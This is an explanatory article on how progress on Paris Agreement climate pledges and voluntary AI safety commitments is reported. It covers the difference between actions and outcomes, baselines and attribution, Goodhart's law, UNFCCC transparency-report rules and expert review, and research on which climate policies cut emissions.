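# Reporting actions or outcomes: how progress on climate pledges and AI safety commitments is tracked

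## What is the difference between reporting an action and reporting an outcome?

Governments that have promised to cut emissions and AI developers that have promised to keep their systems safe publish progress reports, which can describe actions or outcomes. An action is something the government or developer does itself, such as paying households to replace their gas boilers or filtering out dangerous requests to an AI model. An outcome is the change that the action is meant to bring about, such as lower emissions or less harm from AI. A government can truthfully report a subsidy that did not reduce emissions, or a fall in emissions that it did nothing to cause. People tend to confuse actions with outcomes because the hoped-for outcome is usually the reason for the action.

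The climate pledges come from the Paris Agreement, a 2015 treaty that nearly every country has joined. Each country sets its own targets in a nationally determined contribution (NDC) and prepares a new NDC every five years. Every two years it also files a biennial transparency report (BTR). According to *Tracking Progress Under the Paris Agreement*, an overview by the American climate think tank C2ES, the BTR covers both the country's emissions and its progress towards the pledge.

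The AI pledges are newer and looser. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government had added more companies by February 2025. The commitments are voluntary and apply to the most advanced general-purpose models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a plan for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, groups the promises under three headings that it calls outcomes. All three describe what companies do, for instance that they "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", where only the word "effectively" refers to anything beyond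 the company's own conduct.

### From money to outcome

People who evaluate public programmes have standard names for the steps between a decision to spend money and a change in the world. OECD and IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines them. Inputs are the resources, activities are the work, outputs are the goods and services the work produces, outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of the outputs, and impacts are the longer-term effects. Using "outcome" for both kinds of effect does little harm when judging a pledge.

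Britain's Boiler Upgrade Scheme is an example of these steps. It pays part of the cost of a heat pump, an electric device that draws warmth from the outside air or the ground, for homes and small businesses in England and Wales. Ofgem, the energy regulator, runs the scheme, and its *Boiler Upgrade Scheme Annual Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers the early steps. That year, Ofgem received and checked 45,880 applications, issued 39,435 vouchers and paid out £233.1 million in grants. The grants supported 31,104 new heating systems, nearly all of them heat pumps.

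Ofgem could count installations from its own payment records, but the carbon savings have to be estimated. The responsible ministry is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). Its business case for continuing the grants to 2030, *Boiler Upgrade Scheme 2026* (2026), forecasts 350,000 to 436,000 further installations and savings of up to 12.3 to 15.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Nesta, a British innovation charity, put the saving in the scheme's first year at 17,000 tonnes. This is also an estimate, because nobody can meter the gas that the replaced boilers would have burned.

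For the AI case, suppose a developer spends engineers' time and computing power on a filter, a second program that reads each request to the model and blocks those that seem to seek help with, say, making a pathogen. The developer switches the filter on, and over the next month it blocks 10,000 requests. The outcome the developer wants is for fewer people to be hurt than would have been without the filter.

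The developer can count the blocked requests exactly because each one is logged, but it can hardly count the harm prevented, because an attack that somebody gave up on leaves no log entry. The 10,000 blocked requests may have come from biology students, security researchers, one person who tried forty wordings, and people who later got the answer from a different model.

OECD and IsDB add that outputs are within the control of the team doing the work and can be credited to it, which explains much of the appeal of reporting actions. Later effects depend on other people. Even the heat pumps are only partly within the team's control, since a household has to want one. In the scheme's first year, fewer households applied than the ministry had expected. The grants were available, so the action was real, but much of the intended result did not follow.

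### Indicators, proxies and baselines

An indicator is any variable tracked to judge progress, such as pounds paid, heat pumps fitted, requests blocked or tonnes emitted. OECD and IsDB warn that an indicator is always approximate and needs interpretation, even when it is assessed accurately. When indicators come from different points on the chain, one can also show growth while another shows a shortfall. In 2025–26 the heating scheme supported more heat pumps than the year before but, as Nesta pointed out, spent a smaller share of its budget, because the budget had grown by 64%. It spent about 79% of the £295 million available.

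A proxy is an indicator used in place of an outcome that is too hard to observe. The number of heat pumps is a decent proxy for carbon saved, though the saving per heat pump varies a lot. According to Ofgem, around 76% of heat pump grants since 2022 went to replace fossil-fuel heating. The rest include grants for homes that already had electric heating and for new self-built homes, which had no boiler to replace.

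Showing that something has improved also requires a baseline, the level it is compared with. The baseline may be a past value, as in the UK's Paris Agreement pledge to cut emissions by 81% from their 1990 level by 2035. Or it may be a projection of what would otherwise happen, which OECD and IsDB call a counterfactual. The business case for the heating scheme, for example, compares the extension with a future in which the grants stop in March 2026.

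The choice of baseline can determine whether emissions appear to have risen or fallen. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in the year before it adopted a policy and emits 110 million five years later, when it would have emitted 120 million without the policy. Its emissions are 10 million tonnes higher than before the policy and 10 million lower than they would have been without it. Both statements are correct, but a critic can check only the first baseline against records, because the second is an estimate of something that never happened.

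### Who or what caused the change

Attribution means finding out how much of an outcome a given action caused. The action need not be the only cause. OECD and IsDB describe attribution as a matter of extent, after allowing for other programmes, other influences and external shocks.

The simplest method is to ask people. DESNZ's *Evaluation of the Boiler Upgrade Scheme 2025 Interim Report* (2026) surveyed property owners who had received a grant, and 60% said they would have been unlikely to install a low-carbon system without it. The share had been 52% before October 2023, when the ministry raised the grant for heat pumps to £7,500. If the 60% also held for 2025–26, which the survey does not cover, the grant would account for roughly 18,700 of that year's 31,104 systems, and the scheme would have paid the other 12,400 owners for systems they might well have installed anyway. This estimate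 is rough, and the evaluators point out that the answers are self-reported. Some of those owners might also have installed a heat pump without the grant, but several years later, in which case the grant still saved some carbon.

Comparing installations before and after the ministry raised the grant does not isolate the grant's effect. There were just under 1,000 a month before the increase and just under 1,800 a month afterwards, but in May 2024 the ministry also dropped a rule that had required many owners to insulate their lofts and walls first. That change probably caused some of the rise in installations, but the monthly totals do not show how much.

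Sometimes an outcome improves without any action to improve it. In a recession, factories make less and lorries carry less, so emissions fall, and a government that did nothing about the climate can still report lower emissions. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* uses the term "alternative explanation" for any plausible cause of a change other than the programme under study. Evaluators can correct for some of these causes. For a British fund that helps factories cut their energy use, DESNZ collects data on the fuel each site burned and on a "production-adjusted" counterfactual, an estimate of what the site would have burned without the project given how much it produced. If a steelworks cuts its output by a fifth and its fuel use falls by a fifth, the adjusted saving should be about zero. Similarly, misuse of an AI developer's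 model may fall because a rival released a model with weaker safeguards and the people bent on misuse moved to it, in which case the total harm in the world has not fallen.

A real action can also achieve nothing. A grant has no effect if the household would have bought the heat pump that same month anyway, and neither does a filter if everyone it blocks rewords the request and gets through, or finds the same information with a search engine. In other cases, the benefit is only partly offset. In its 2022 impact assessment of the heating scheme, the UK government noted that some households, mainly those with direct electric heating, might respond to lower bills by using more heat, a "rebound effect" that would reduce the carbon saving. It did not estimate the size of this effect because it lacked evidence about how people heat their homes.

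### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Measurement can be difficult even when the reporting party is honest. A party may also have an incentive to game the measure, which means improving the reported figure without improving what it stands for. This can be done with accurate numbers. Ofgem issued 39,435 vouchers in 2025–26 and paid for 31,104 installations. Vouchers last only three to six months, and some lapse unused. A minister who wanted a larger figure could truthfully report the number of vouchers issued instead of the number of installations.

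DESNZ lists both gaming and fraud among the scheme's risks, which it reviews every quarter. Ofgem audited 1,042 applications during the year and found 93.1% of them compliant at the first check. These audits are a good way to establish that an action took place under the rules, but they don't show whether the household would have bought a heat pump without the money.

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He proposed it in a paper on monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he later called it a "throwaway remark". He was discussing attempts to steer an economy by setting targets for the money supply, and said that a regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known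 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

The imaginary filter shows how this happens. When nobody is judged by the number of blocked requests, a rise may be a fair sign that the filter is catching more dangerous ones. If a regulator or the company's own board starts judging the safety team by that number, the quickest way to raise it is to widen the filter until it blocks ordinary chemistry questions. The count then rises without reducing harm, so a higher count is no longer a good sign that the filter is catching more dangerous requests.

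*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the problem as overuse. A metric can help to improve a system at first, but it fails when people push on it so hard that further gains do nothing or do damage. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is therefore too strong if it is taken to mean that targets are always useless. The paper also finds several distinct ways that metrics fail, so a single precaution is unlikely to cover them all.

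### Where three kinds of AI safety report fall

An AI developer can report its safeguards, its evaluation results or a reduction in risk. A safeguard is a measure against harm, such as the filter or protection against model theft, and installing one is an action. An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well a safeguard holds, and its result is a proxy. If testers send the filter 1,000 dangerous requests and it stops 970, its 97% success rate applies to requests the testers thought of, but real attackers write their own. Risk reduction is a fall in expected harm against a stated baseline, and it belongs at the outcome end of the chain.

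Evaluations can cause confusion because running one is itself an action. "We tested the model" is true even if the model failed badly, and a developer that had promised only to test it would have kept its promise.

| What the developer reports | What kind of report it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We installed a filter" | Action | Whether the filter works |
| "We tested the filter" | Action | What the test found |
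| "The filter stopped 97% of test requests" | Proxy | Whether real attackers do any better than the testers |
| "The filter halved the expected harm" | Outcome against a baseline | How anyone estimated the harm with and without the filter |

A reduction in risk is harder to establish than a cut in emissions. Suppose one kind of harm, of size *H*, has probability *p*₀ in a given year without the safeguard and *p*₁ with it. The reduction in risk is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*. A country that compares its emissions with a projection has to estimate what would have happened, but it can calculate what did happen from records of the fuel it burned. The developer has to estimate both probabilities. If the harm is rare, a year without it provides little evidence about either probability, because such a year was the most likely result with or without the safeguard.

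## What must countries report about their climate pledges?

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge, but all countries report on their pledges under the same rules. The rules are in *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (UNFCCC, 2018), which governments adopted as decision 18/CMA.1. Governments negotiated the Paris Agreement under an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose secretariat publishes the countries' reports.

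An annex to the decision sets out what goes into a biennial transparency report. Countries report on pledges to cut emissions in two parallel ways. First, a country chooses one or more indicators and compares their latest values with a starting point. Second, it lists its policies and measures, the treaty's term for laws, taxes, programmes and other actions. Every country must also provide an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, whatever its pledge is about, so readers can usually look up a country's emissions even if its chosen indicators measure something else.

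The verb in each paragraph of the reporting rules determines how binding it is. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" or "encouraged" an option. Developing countries can follow looser versions of certain paragraphs if they judge that they lack the capacity to follow the full versions. The poorest countries and small island states can choose how much to submit.

### The indicator track

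A country first describes its pledge: the target, the target year, the reference point, and the sectors and gases it covers. It then selects its indicators under paragraph 65. These must be relevant to the pledge, but they can be numbers or descriptions, and nobody else has to approve them. An indicator can track an outcome or an action. The examples in paragraph 66 include net emissions, the percentage of renewable energy, hectares of reforestation and "relevant qualitative indicators for a specific policy or measure".

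For each indicator, the country gives a reference value (paragraph 67) and the most recent value for each year of the pledge period (paragraph 68), and compares the two (paragraph 69). It reports all of this in a "structured summary" (paragraph 77), whose main part is table 4 of the UN's standard reporting tables. Definitions and methods go in separate tables.

The reference value can change later. If a country finds that it has been undercounting methane from landfills, it has to recalculate the earlier years as well as the latest one, and update the indicator to match. Otherwise the improved count would look like a rise in emissions.

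In the first report that contains data for the final year of its pledge period, a country states whether it met its target (paragraph 70). Inventories may run two years behind, so for a 2030 target this will normally be the report due at the end of 2032. Developing countries that use the looser rules can run three years behind, which could delay their answer until 2034.

### One indicator worked through the table

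The European Union pledged to cut its net emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. Net emissions are emissions minus the carbon that forests and soils absorb. The text of the EU's first report, in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)552* (2024), gives a fall of 31.8% by 2022. The indicator used to track the pledge is measured in millions of tonnes.

| Part of the summary | Value, with 1990 set to 100 |
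|---|---|
| Indicator | Annual net emissions covered by the pledge |
| Reference value, 1990 | 100 |
| Latest value, 2022 | 68.2 |
| Target, 2030 | 45 or lower |
| Comparison of latest value with reference value | 31.8% lower |

Paragraph 69 requires only the comparison in the last row, so readers have to work out for themselves whether the EU is on course. By 2022, 32 years into the 40-year period, the EU had achieved 31.8 of the 55 percentage points of reduction it promised, or about 58%. To achieve the remaining 23.2 points in eight years, it has to cut 2.9 points a year, compared with an average of about 1 point a year from 1990 to 2022.

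The same report also gives a fall of 32.6%, and both figures are correct. The 32.6% comes from the ordinary emissions inventory, which leaves out international flights and shipping, while the pledge includes some of them. The gap is small here, but it shows why the rules require countries to explain any difference between an indicator and the inventory.

The summary table has no column for causes, so a country with the same decline caused by a collapse in heavy industry would fill it in the same way. Elsewhere in its report, the European Commission attributes the 31.8% decline to less coal, more renewable energy, better energy efficiency and climate policy, but does not say how much each contributed.

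### What countries choose to count

The EU uses that one indicator for its whole pledge, and South Africa also uses a single figure for total emissions. Other countries track their progress very differently. *Indicators for Tracking NDC Progress* (Leonardi, Romano and Vitullo, 2026), a guide for the Initiative for Climate Action Transparency (ICAT), collects examples from the first reports.

China has a set of five, which follow the separate promises in its pledge:

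- annual emissions
- carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output
- the volume of wood in its forests
- the share of non-fossil fuels in its energy use
- installed wind and solar capacity

A country's total emissions can rise while its emissions per unit of output fall. China promised to cut its emissions per unit of output by more than 65% from the 2005 level by 2030. If its economy were four times as large as in 2005, a cut of exactly 65% would leave total emissions 40% higher than in 2005 (4 × 0.35 = 1.4). China also promised that its emissions would peak before 2030. Annual figures are of little help in tracking that kind of promise until the date arrives, because emissions may rise in the meantime and the country usually names no level for the peak.

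Cuba's indicators include the number of efficient appliances introduced each year, with separate entries for solar heaters, LED lights, stoves and solar pumps. These are outputs, in the previous section's terms. A count of LED lights doesn't distinguish those that replaced older bulbs from those that lit rooms that had been dark, just as the count of British heat pumps included some in new houses that never had a boiler. Cuba also reports closer proxies for emissions, such as the share of its electricity that comes from renewable sources, and for pig farming it reports an estimate of the emission cuts themselves.

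The indicator furthest from an outcome in the guide is the number of staff who monitor forests in the field. Leonardi and colleagues took it from a report submitted by a country they do not name. Staff are an input, and their number could rise because illegal logging has got worse and the government has sent more rangers. The guide describes this indicator as a complement to another, meant to show how seriously a government takes forest monitoring. It may do that well enough, but it would be a poor measure of how much carbon the forests hold.

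All of these are allowed, so two countries' progress tables can have the same columns but contain quite different kinds of information. The "latest value" column may show tonnes of carbon dioxide in one report and a number of stoves in another.

### The measures track

Under paragraph 80, each country must give information on the policies and measures that support its pledge, focusing on those with the largest effect on emissions. Under paragraph 82, the table gives each measure's name, description, objectives, type of instrument and status, the sectors and gases it affects, the year it started and who runs it. The status is "planned", "adopted" or "implemented", so a government can list a tax it is still considering if it labels the tax "planned".

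For example, a row for Britain's heat pump grants would list the policy type as an economic instrument, the status as "implemented", the target as carbon dioxide from heating, and the administrator as Ofgem. A ministry official could fill in most of this without looking it up.

The columns that are difficult to fill in come from paragraph 85, under which each country estimates the "expected and achieved" emission reductions for its measures. Expected reductions are forecasts, like the ministry's figure for extending the grants to 2030. Achieved reductions are estimates for past periods, like Nesta's figure for the scheme's first year. Countries have to provide both estimates only "to the extent possible". The same words apply to the whole list in paragraph 82, but they matter most here because, while a ministry can always name its policy, it often doesn't know how much the policy reduced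 emissions.

Countries must also describe the methods behind their estimates, again only as far as the information is available. They "should" identify measures that have ended since the last report and explain why. Reporting costs is optional, and so is explaining how the measures interact. Without that explanation, the estimates are hard to add up. Suppose a carbon tax and a subsidy for wind farms would each have been enough to close the same coal plant, which emitted 3 million tonnes a year. The government could credit each measure with the full 3 million tonnes, and the savings in the table would then add up to 6 million, twice what the plant emitted.

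Countries also do not have to reconcile the two tracks. A government can report on the indicator track that emissions fell by 10 million tonnes, and on the measures track that its policies avoided 25 million tonnes. Both may be true if emissions would have risen by 15 million tonnes without those policies. Paragraph 89 comes closest to linking the tracks. Under it, countries "should, to the extent possible" provide information on how their measures are changing longer-term emission trends.

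### Why forecasts do not count as progress

Reports also contain emissions projections. The standard "with measures" projection covers policies that the government has adopted or implemented. Countries may add a "with additional measures" projection, which also includes planned policies, and a "without measures" projection, which excludes all of these policies. Developing countries that need flexibility can skip projections altogether.

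Paragraph 93 bars countries from using projections to assess progress towards a pledge, on the grounds that projections are "indicative" of the effect that policies may have on future trends. Projections also depend on assumptions about economic growth, fuel prices and technology, so without the rule a government could choose optimistic assumptions and report progress before any had happened. If it used the "additional measures" projection, it could also take credit for laws that its parliament later rejected.

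The European Commission, for example, projected that with additional measures the EU's net emissions in 2030 could be 47% below the 1990 level, counting international flights and shipping. Only the 31.8% reduction by 2022 counts as progress. The projection is still useful because it showed early on that the EU would need further policies to reach 55%.

The one exception is a pledge to keep emissions a certain percentage below a projected baseline, because the target can't be calculated without the projection. UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), the secretariat's synthesis of the first reports, classes 28 of the 79 pledges it examined as this kind. Countries with these pledges can be on track while their emissions rise, and they have a reason to forecast high emissions, since a higher baseline makes the pledge easier to meet.

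### How countries filled in the tables

The synthesis came out in October 2025 and covers reports that arrived by 15 April of that year. It includes 79 parties that reported indicators, with the EU counted once because its 27 member states share a pledge. Together they used 248 indicators, most of them numerical. Sixty parties chose one indicator each. The other 19 chose between 2 and 37 each, for a total of 188, or about ten per party.

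Sixty-five of the 79 countries had pledges expressed purely in terms of greenhouse gases, and for most such pledges one emissions figure is the obvious thing to track, so a single indicator doesn't mean a report is thin. A long list of indicators may mean that a country made many separate promises, or that it added supporting indicators only loosely connected to its target. In the second case, the secretariat considered only the main indicators when it assessed progress.

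A more basic problem was missing information. Twenty of the 79 left out table 4 or submitted it blank, although it is central to the indicator track, so the secretariat's staff had to search the text of those reports for the figures. For 11 of the 79, staff could not assess progress because the indicators, reference points or baselines were missing or inconsistent. The next section covers the progress of the remaining 68.

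On the measures track, 91 parties listed 4,816 policies and measures. This group differs from the 79 because it counts EU member states individually. About three-quarters of the measures were listed as "implemented", and the rest were adopted or planned. Far fewer included an estimate of how much they had already changed emissions.

| Policies and measures in the first reports | Number | Share of total |
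|---|---|---|
| All those listed | 4,816 | 100% |
| With any estimate of emission cuts | 2,122 | 44% |
| With an estimate of expected cuts | 1,672 | 35% |
| With an estimate of cuts achieved | 655 | 14% |

Some measures had both kinds of estimate, so the last two rows add up to more than the row above them. The 14% is slightly unfair because it counts planned policies, which cannot have achieved anything yet. But even if all 655 estimates were for the roughly 3,600 implemented measures, fewer than one in five of those measures had one.

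A number can be missing for reasons other than neglect. For 272 measures, the country included the effect in its estimate for another measure, which is a sensible way to avoid double counting. Fourteen countries invoked the looser rules for developing countries for a total of 244 measures. Some measures, such as a law that sets up a climate council, may never have an effect that anyone could isolate.

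For 2030, the year that countries used most often, 46 parties gave estimates for 1,345 measures, which add up to savings of 7.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The UNFCCC synthesis warns against reading this total as the amount by which emissions will fall from today's level, because countries use different methods and often compare a policy with a hypothetical scenario that may be based on market conditions from decades ago. Part of the total is therefore a saving that has already happened, or an increase that never happened.

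So in reporting on their measures, countries mostly listed actions. The rules include a column for one outcome, the reductions achieved, but countries usually left it empty.

Some people who compile the reports say they have difficulty calculating the effects of policies. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), published by Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes the results of a workshop in Bangkok with about 80 participants from 37 countries and various organisations. Besides naming this difficulty, participants suggested clarifying what "to the extent possible" means and letting countries estimate the effects sector by sector. These were the views of individuals, and other participants did not necessarily share them.

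### What the expert reviewers may check

After a country submits its report, a team of experts reviews it. Governments and some international organisations nominate the experts, who complete a training programme and serve in a personal capacity. Each team has two leaders, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. For a first report, the team normally visits the country, though developing countries that need flexibility can choose to be reviewed from a central location instead.

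The review centres on a single week. The team should send its first questions at least four weeks beforehand, and at the end of the week it gives the country a draft list of things to improve. If the country has not met a "shall" requirement, the team makes a "recommendation"; for weaker provisions, it offers an "encouragement". The team then has two months to draft its report, and the country has a month to comment, or three months under the looser rules. The whole process should take no more than a year. The EU's review week was 17 to 21 February 2025 in Brussels, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report*.

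The reviewers check whether the report is consistent with the rules, and they consider how the country is carrying out its pledge. They can ask for a missing reference value, an unexplained method or a blank table. But paragraph 149 puts the most important judgements out of bounds. Reviewers may not:

- make political judgements
- review whether the pledge is adequate or appropriate
- review whether the chosen indicators are adequate or appropriate
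- review "the adequacy of a Party's domestic actions"
- question a developing country's decision to use the looser rules

Leonardi and colleagues explain that a review team may ask a country for an explanation if it cannot see how an indicator relates to the pledge. If a country that counts its forest-monitoring staff answers that more staff means better enforcement, and fills in the table properly, the team has no grounds to recommend that it report the area of forest cut down instead. A team can also point out that a government gave no estimates for its measures, but the government can reply that estimates are due only "to the extent possible" and that it could not produce them. The team cannot conclude that the measures are too weak to meet the target.

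These limits were deliberate. Paragraph 148 requires the review to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and to respect national sovereignty. Governments that write their own pledges were unlikely to let a panel of foreign experts grade them. A clean review is therefore good evidence that a country has reported what the rules require, but almost no evidence that it has promised or done enough.

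After the review, each country takes questions from other governments in a session called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Governments can ask about each other's policies, but participants in the GIZ workshop stressed that the session is for sharing experience rather than reviewing. Some participants also found the expert review too slow and said small countries struggled to answer so many questions in the time available.

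### The second reports and the review of the rules

The second reports are due at the end of December 2026. For most countries, the first reports covered only 2021 and 2022 of the pledge period, when emissions were still fluctuating because of the pandemic and the recovery. The second reports should be more informative because two more years of data will make trends easier to see. Participants at the Bangkok workshop also said they planned to improve their indicators and their estimates of what policies achieve.

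Leonardi and colleagues found that 117 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement had filed a first report by December 2025, a year after the deadline. The poorest countries and small island states, 75 in all, have no fixed deadline. Some of them are among the 117, however, so at least some of the 78 parties that had not filed were late.

UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) found that 90 developing countries had submitted first reports by mid-May 2026. Many of them rely on a few trained people and on foreign consultants, and they often pay for the work with project money that can run out before the next report. If the person who understood the tables has left, the second report may be no easier than the first. Countries also said that they lacked data and standard indicators for tracking progress. A few said that they have to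 consider the cost of collecting data before they commit to an indicator.

Decision 18/CMA.1 requires governments to review these reporting rules for the first time, and update them as appropriate, "no later than 2028". In a March 2026 discussion paper, C2ES noted that this leaves the start date open and makes COP33, the 2028 UN climate conference, the effective deadline. It urged governments to set a start date and milestones early, and suggested that they could do so at COP31, the 2026 conference.

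C2ES's candidates for revision include the way countries organise and assess their policies and measures, along with paragraphs that governments have found ambiguous or even contradictory. The Bangkok participants wanted guidance on how to change an indicator from one report to the next, which matters because switching indicators can interrupt a country's record of progress. They also wanted to know which pledge to report on when a country has two at once, such as one for 2030 and another for 2035.

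C2ES prefers such clarifications to renegotiating the political compromises of 2018, which presumably include the ban on judging adequacy. If governments cannot agree on changes by 2028, the current rules stay in force.

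## Do more climate policies mean lower emissions?

The first transparency reports contain both lists of policies and emissions figures, so readers can compare the two. The UNFCCC found that every reporting country had started to carry out its pledge, by using or setting up institutions for the purpose and by planning, adopting or implementing policies. This standard is easy to meet, since even a planned policy counts as a step.

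The indicators gave a more mixed picture. The secretariat looked at 79 parties:

| Result | Number of parties |
|---|---|
| Moved nearer to the target | 50 |
| Need additional efforts | 10 |
| Mixed, with only some indicators on track | 8 |
| Not possible to assess | 11 |

The 50 parties that moved nearer to their targets produced 58.6% of global emissions in 2020. For some, progress meant only staying below a projected baseline, so their emissions did not necessarily fall.

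Between 2005 and 2021, total emissions, excluding forests and land use, rose by 15.6% across the 81 parties with figures for 2005, 2020 and 2021. These parties produced about 69% of the world's emissions. The secretariat says that policies did reduce emissions, but that growth in population (13.8%) and in the economy (46.6%) outweighed the reductions. The figures are compatible with this explanation but don't prove it. They imply that emissions per unit of economic output fell by about 21%, and policies probably caused some of that. But the ratio also falls when an economy shifts from steel to services, or when efficient machines become cheaper. The secretariat did not add up the countries' "without measures" scenarios, because few countries had produced one and their methods varied too much.

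The rise also doesn't show that the reported policies failed. According to a web summary of UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), most of them took effect after 2020, so they had little or no time to affect emissions by 2021.

### What two years of data can show

For most countries, the indicators in the first reports show at most one year-on-year change, from 2021 to 2022, and the pandemic distorted both years. Emissions rose by 4.0% from 2020 to 2021 among the 105 parties with data for both years, mainly because economies were recovering.

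Suppose a country's policies lower its emissions by 2% a year, but an economic recovery adds 5% in one year. The country appears to be moving away from its target even though its policies are working as planned. A slow recovery can also make a country appear to be making progress when its policies achieve nothing.

Two years of data are more useful for showing where a country stands relative to its reference value and its target. That position reflects everything that has happened since the reference year, which is often decades before the current pledge, so it can't show whether a policy adopted in 2021 is working.

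### Looking for the falls in emissions first

To find out whether policies lowered emissions, researchers need a longer record and an estimate of what emissions would have been without those policies. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) covers about 1,500 cases in which a government adopted or tightened a policy between 1998 and 2022. The 41 countries in the study produced 81% of global emissions in 2019.

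Evaluators usually pick a policy and ask what happened after it started. This is impractical with 1,500 policies, because every country has adopted some of them, which leaves none for comparison. The researchers instead searched for large, sudden falls in carbon dioxide emissions, then checked which policies the country had introduced around that time.

The researchers analysed buildings, electricity, industry and transport separately, and did the same for developed and developing economies. A statistical model predicted each country's emissions from its economic output, its population, the weather and its own past trend. An algorithm then searched for "breaks", meaning drops that the model could not explain and that the comparison countries did not share. This extends a standard method called difference-in-differences. If a country's transport emissions fall by 10% while those of similar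 countries rise by 2%, the estimated effect is a cut of about 12%. The algorithm was not given the dates when governments had acted, so the researchers' opinions about particular policies could not influence which breaks it found.

It found 69:

| Sector | Breaks | Average fall in the sector's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% |
| Transport | 19 | 12.6% |
| Industry | 16 | 18.4% |
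| Electricity | 10 | 26.0% |
| All four | 69 | 19.4% |

For 63 of the 69 breaks, the OECD's climate policy database listed at least one policy that the country had adopted or tightened within a two-year interval around the break. Stechemesser and colleagues call these successful interventions and estimate that together they cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The other six breaks had no matching policy in the database, so either something else caused them or the database was missing the policy that did.

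The matching is probably the weakest step. With 1,500 policies spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, the average country introduced or tightened a policy in each sector every two to three years, so a period of a few years around a random date would often include one. Chance matches are less common than this average suggests because policies tend to cluster. Even so, a match is only moderate evidence that the policy caused the fall.

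The evidence is stronger where other studies have found similar effects. The algorithm found breaks in the United Kingdom's electricity emissions in 2015 and 2016, after the government introduced a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013. Earlier studies had found that this price cut emissions considerably. But the database showed that the government had also tightened air pollution standards, supported renewable energy and announced the end of coal power, so the carbon price may not have caused the whole reduction.

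### Which combinations worked

About 70% of the breaks coincided with two or more policies, and most types of policy were associated with larger falls when governments combined them with others. In buildings, bans and phase-outs (of oil boilers, for example) were associated with an average fall of about 32% when combined with other policies and about 13% on their own. Energy labels and cuts to fossil fuel subsidies coincided with breaks only when combined with other policies. The main exception was taxes, in which the researchers included emissions trading. They were associated with falls that were about as large or larger when used alone.

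The best choice also depended on the sector and the country's wealth. In industry in developed economies, pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successes. Combining policies had the most potential in transport. *What Works* (2024), published by PIK, the Potsdam research institute where several of the researchers work, gives the example of the United States, which combined tax incentives and subsidies for cleaner vehicles with efficiency standards.

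In developing economies, the researchers found no case in which pricing led to a large fall in electricity emissions, although about 13% of the policies there were pricing measures. OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) attributes this partly to low prices. The researchers also mention electricity markets where the state still controls prices or supply. This group had very few successes to compare, so one or two more cases could change its percentages a lot.

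Stechemesser and colleagues could not tell whether one policy in a mix caused most of the fall in emissions, or whether another policy made the fall smaller. Governments that adopt several policies at once may also be more determined in other ways, such as by enforcing rules more strictly, which could explain some of the apparent benefit of combining policies.

### Why 63 out of 1,500 is not a success rate

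Dividing 63 by 1,500 gives about 4%, but the study does not support the conclusion that the other 96% of policies failed. Anthropocene Magazine drew roughly that conclusion in its 2024 headline, *Most climate policies flop*.

Most of the 63 events involved several policies, so more than 63 policies contributed. The method also misses smaller effects, because it could detect a break only if a sector's emissions fell by at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the case. It would have missed a policy that cut transport emissions by 3%, although ten such policies could matter a great deal. The savings from Britain's heat pump grants would have been far too small to detect.

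The list of policies runs to 2022, but the search for breaks ended in 2020, so the latest policies had little or no chance of being matched to a break. The researchers also controlled for EU-wide policies, so an EU rule that lowered emissions equally in all member states would not produce a break in any of them. If a policy works gradually, its effect may be hard to distinguish from the country's existing trend.

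The average fall of 19.4% also doesn't show what a new policy will achieve, because it covers only cases that the researchers found by looking for large falls. They warn against treating it as a typical effect. A review of more than 220 policy evaluations by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found smaller effects. Electricity policies kept emissions 9% below the baseline on average, compared with 26% for the breaks in that sector, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026). Economic measures such as carbon taxes kept emissions 5% to 13% below the baseline, depending on the sector. The 9% is closer to what a government should expect, but it may still be too high for an average policy, since researchers mostly evaluate prominent ones. UNEP cautioned that the evidence comes from particular countries, sectors and periods.

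The magazine was also too optimistic in suggesting that governments could close the emissions gap by copying the successes. This gap is the difference between the emissions that countries' pledges would lead to and those compatible with the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. Stechemesser and colleagues calculated that if all 41 countries achieved one average-sized success in every sector before 2030, they would close 26% of the gap as UNEP estimated it in 2022. If they instead matched the largest success found in each sector, they would close 41%.

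### More policies and rising emissions

The study uses the OECD's Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework, which tracks which policies governments adopt and how demanding those policies are (their stringency). The version used in the study distinguishes 48 types of policy and draws on official data that governments have verified. Recording stringency is a clear improvement on a plain list, in which a carbon tax of €2 a tonne and one of €100 each count as one policy. But stringency still describes what a government did, and a strict tax with exemptions for the largest polluters might do little to cut emissions.

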